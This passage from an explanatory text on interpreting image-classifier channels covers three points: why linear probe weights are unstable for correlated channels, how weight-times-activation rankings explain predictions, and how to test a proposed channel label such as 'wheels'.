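where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the channels' correlations with the label and ρ is their correlation with each other. Let *r*₁ be 0.5, *r*₂ 0.4 and ρ 0.9. The weights are then 0.74 and −0.26, so the second channel looks like evidence against the class even though it tends to be higher when the class is present. If *r*₂ were 0.5 instead, both weights would be 0.26. A slightly different sample of training images could thus reverse the sign of a weight and cut the other by almost two thirds. A softmax probe has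 the same problem, and regularisation reduces it without removing it.

A weight measures what a channel adds once the probe has all the others, while a picture shows the channel on its own. The covariance between each channel and the probe's score matches the pictures better, and is 0.5 and 0.4 in the first case. Refitting the probe on resampled training images also shows which channels stay near the top.

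Zhou and colleagues rank channels by weight times pooled activation to explain a single prediction. For a photograph that a classifier labelled as gardening, the top channels were detectors for a person, an arm, a plate and a potted plant. The ranking also helps explain mistakes. In another gardening photograph, which the classifier mislabelled as cutting vegetables, one of the top channels was a table detector that had responded to the ground.

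Step 3 includes weaker responses because the top nine images can miss a second meaning. A channel might respond most strongly to wheels and at 70% of that strength to clocks. In that case, only the photographs that activate it moderately would show clocks. Borowski and colleagues found that people predicted a channel's responses better when they saw both the images that activate it least and those that activate it most.

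For step 4, suppose the proposed meaning is "wheels". A researcher could collect 100 pairs of new photographs that differ mainly in whether a wheel is visible, such as the same car in the open and behind a low wall. If the channel's mean is higher for the photograph with the visible wheel in 95 pairs, that is initial evidence for the name. Photographs of plates and clocks would then show whether "round objects" is more accurate. If "wheels" is right, covering the wheel should also lower the channel's mean more than covering an equally large area elsewhere. Testing whether the network uses the channel to recognise cars would require removing the channel and measuring how the output changes.
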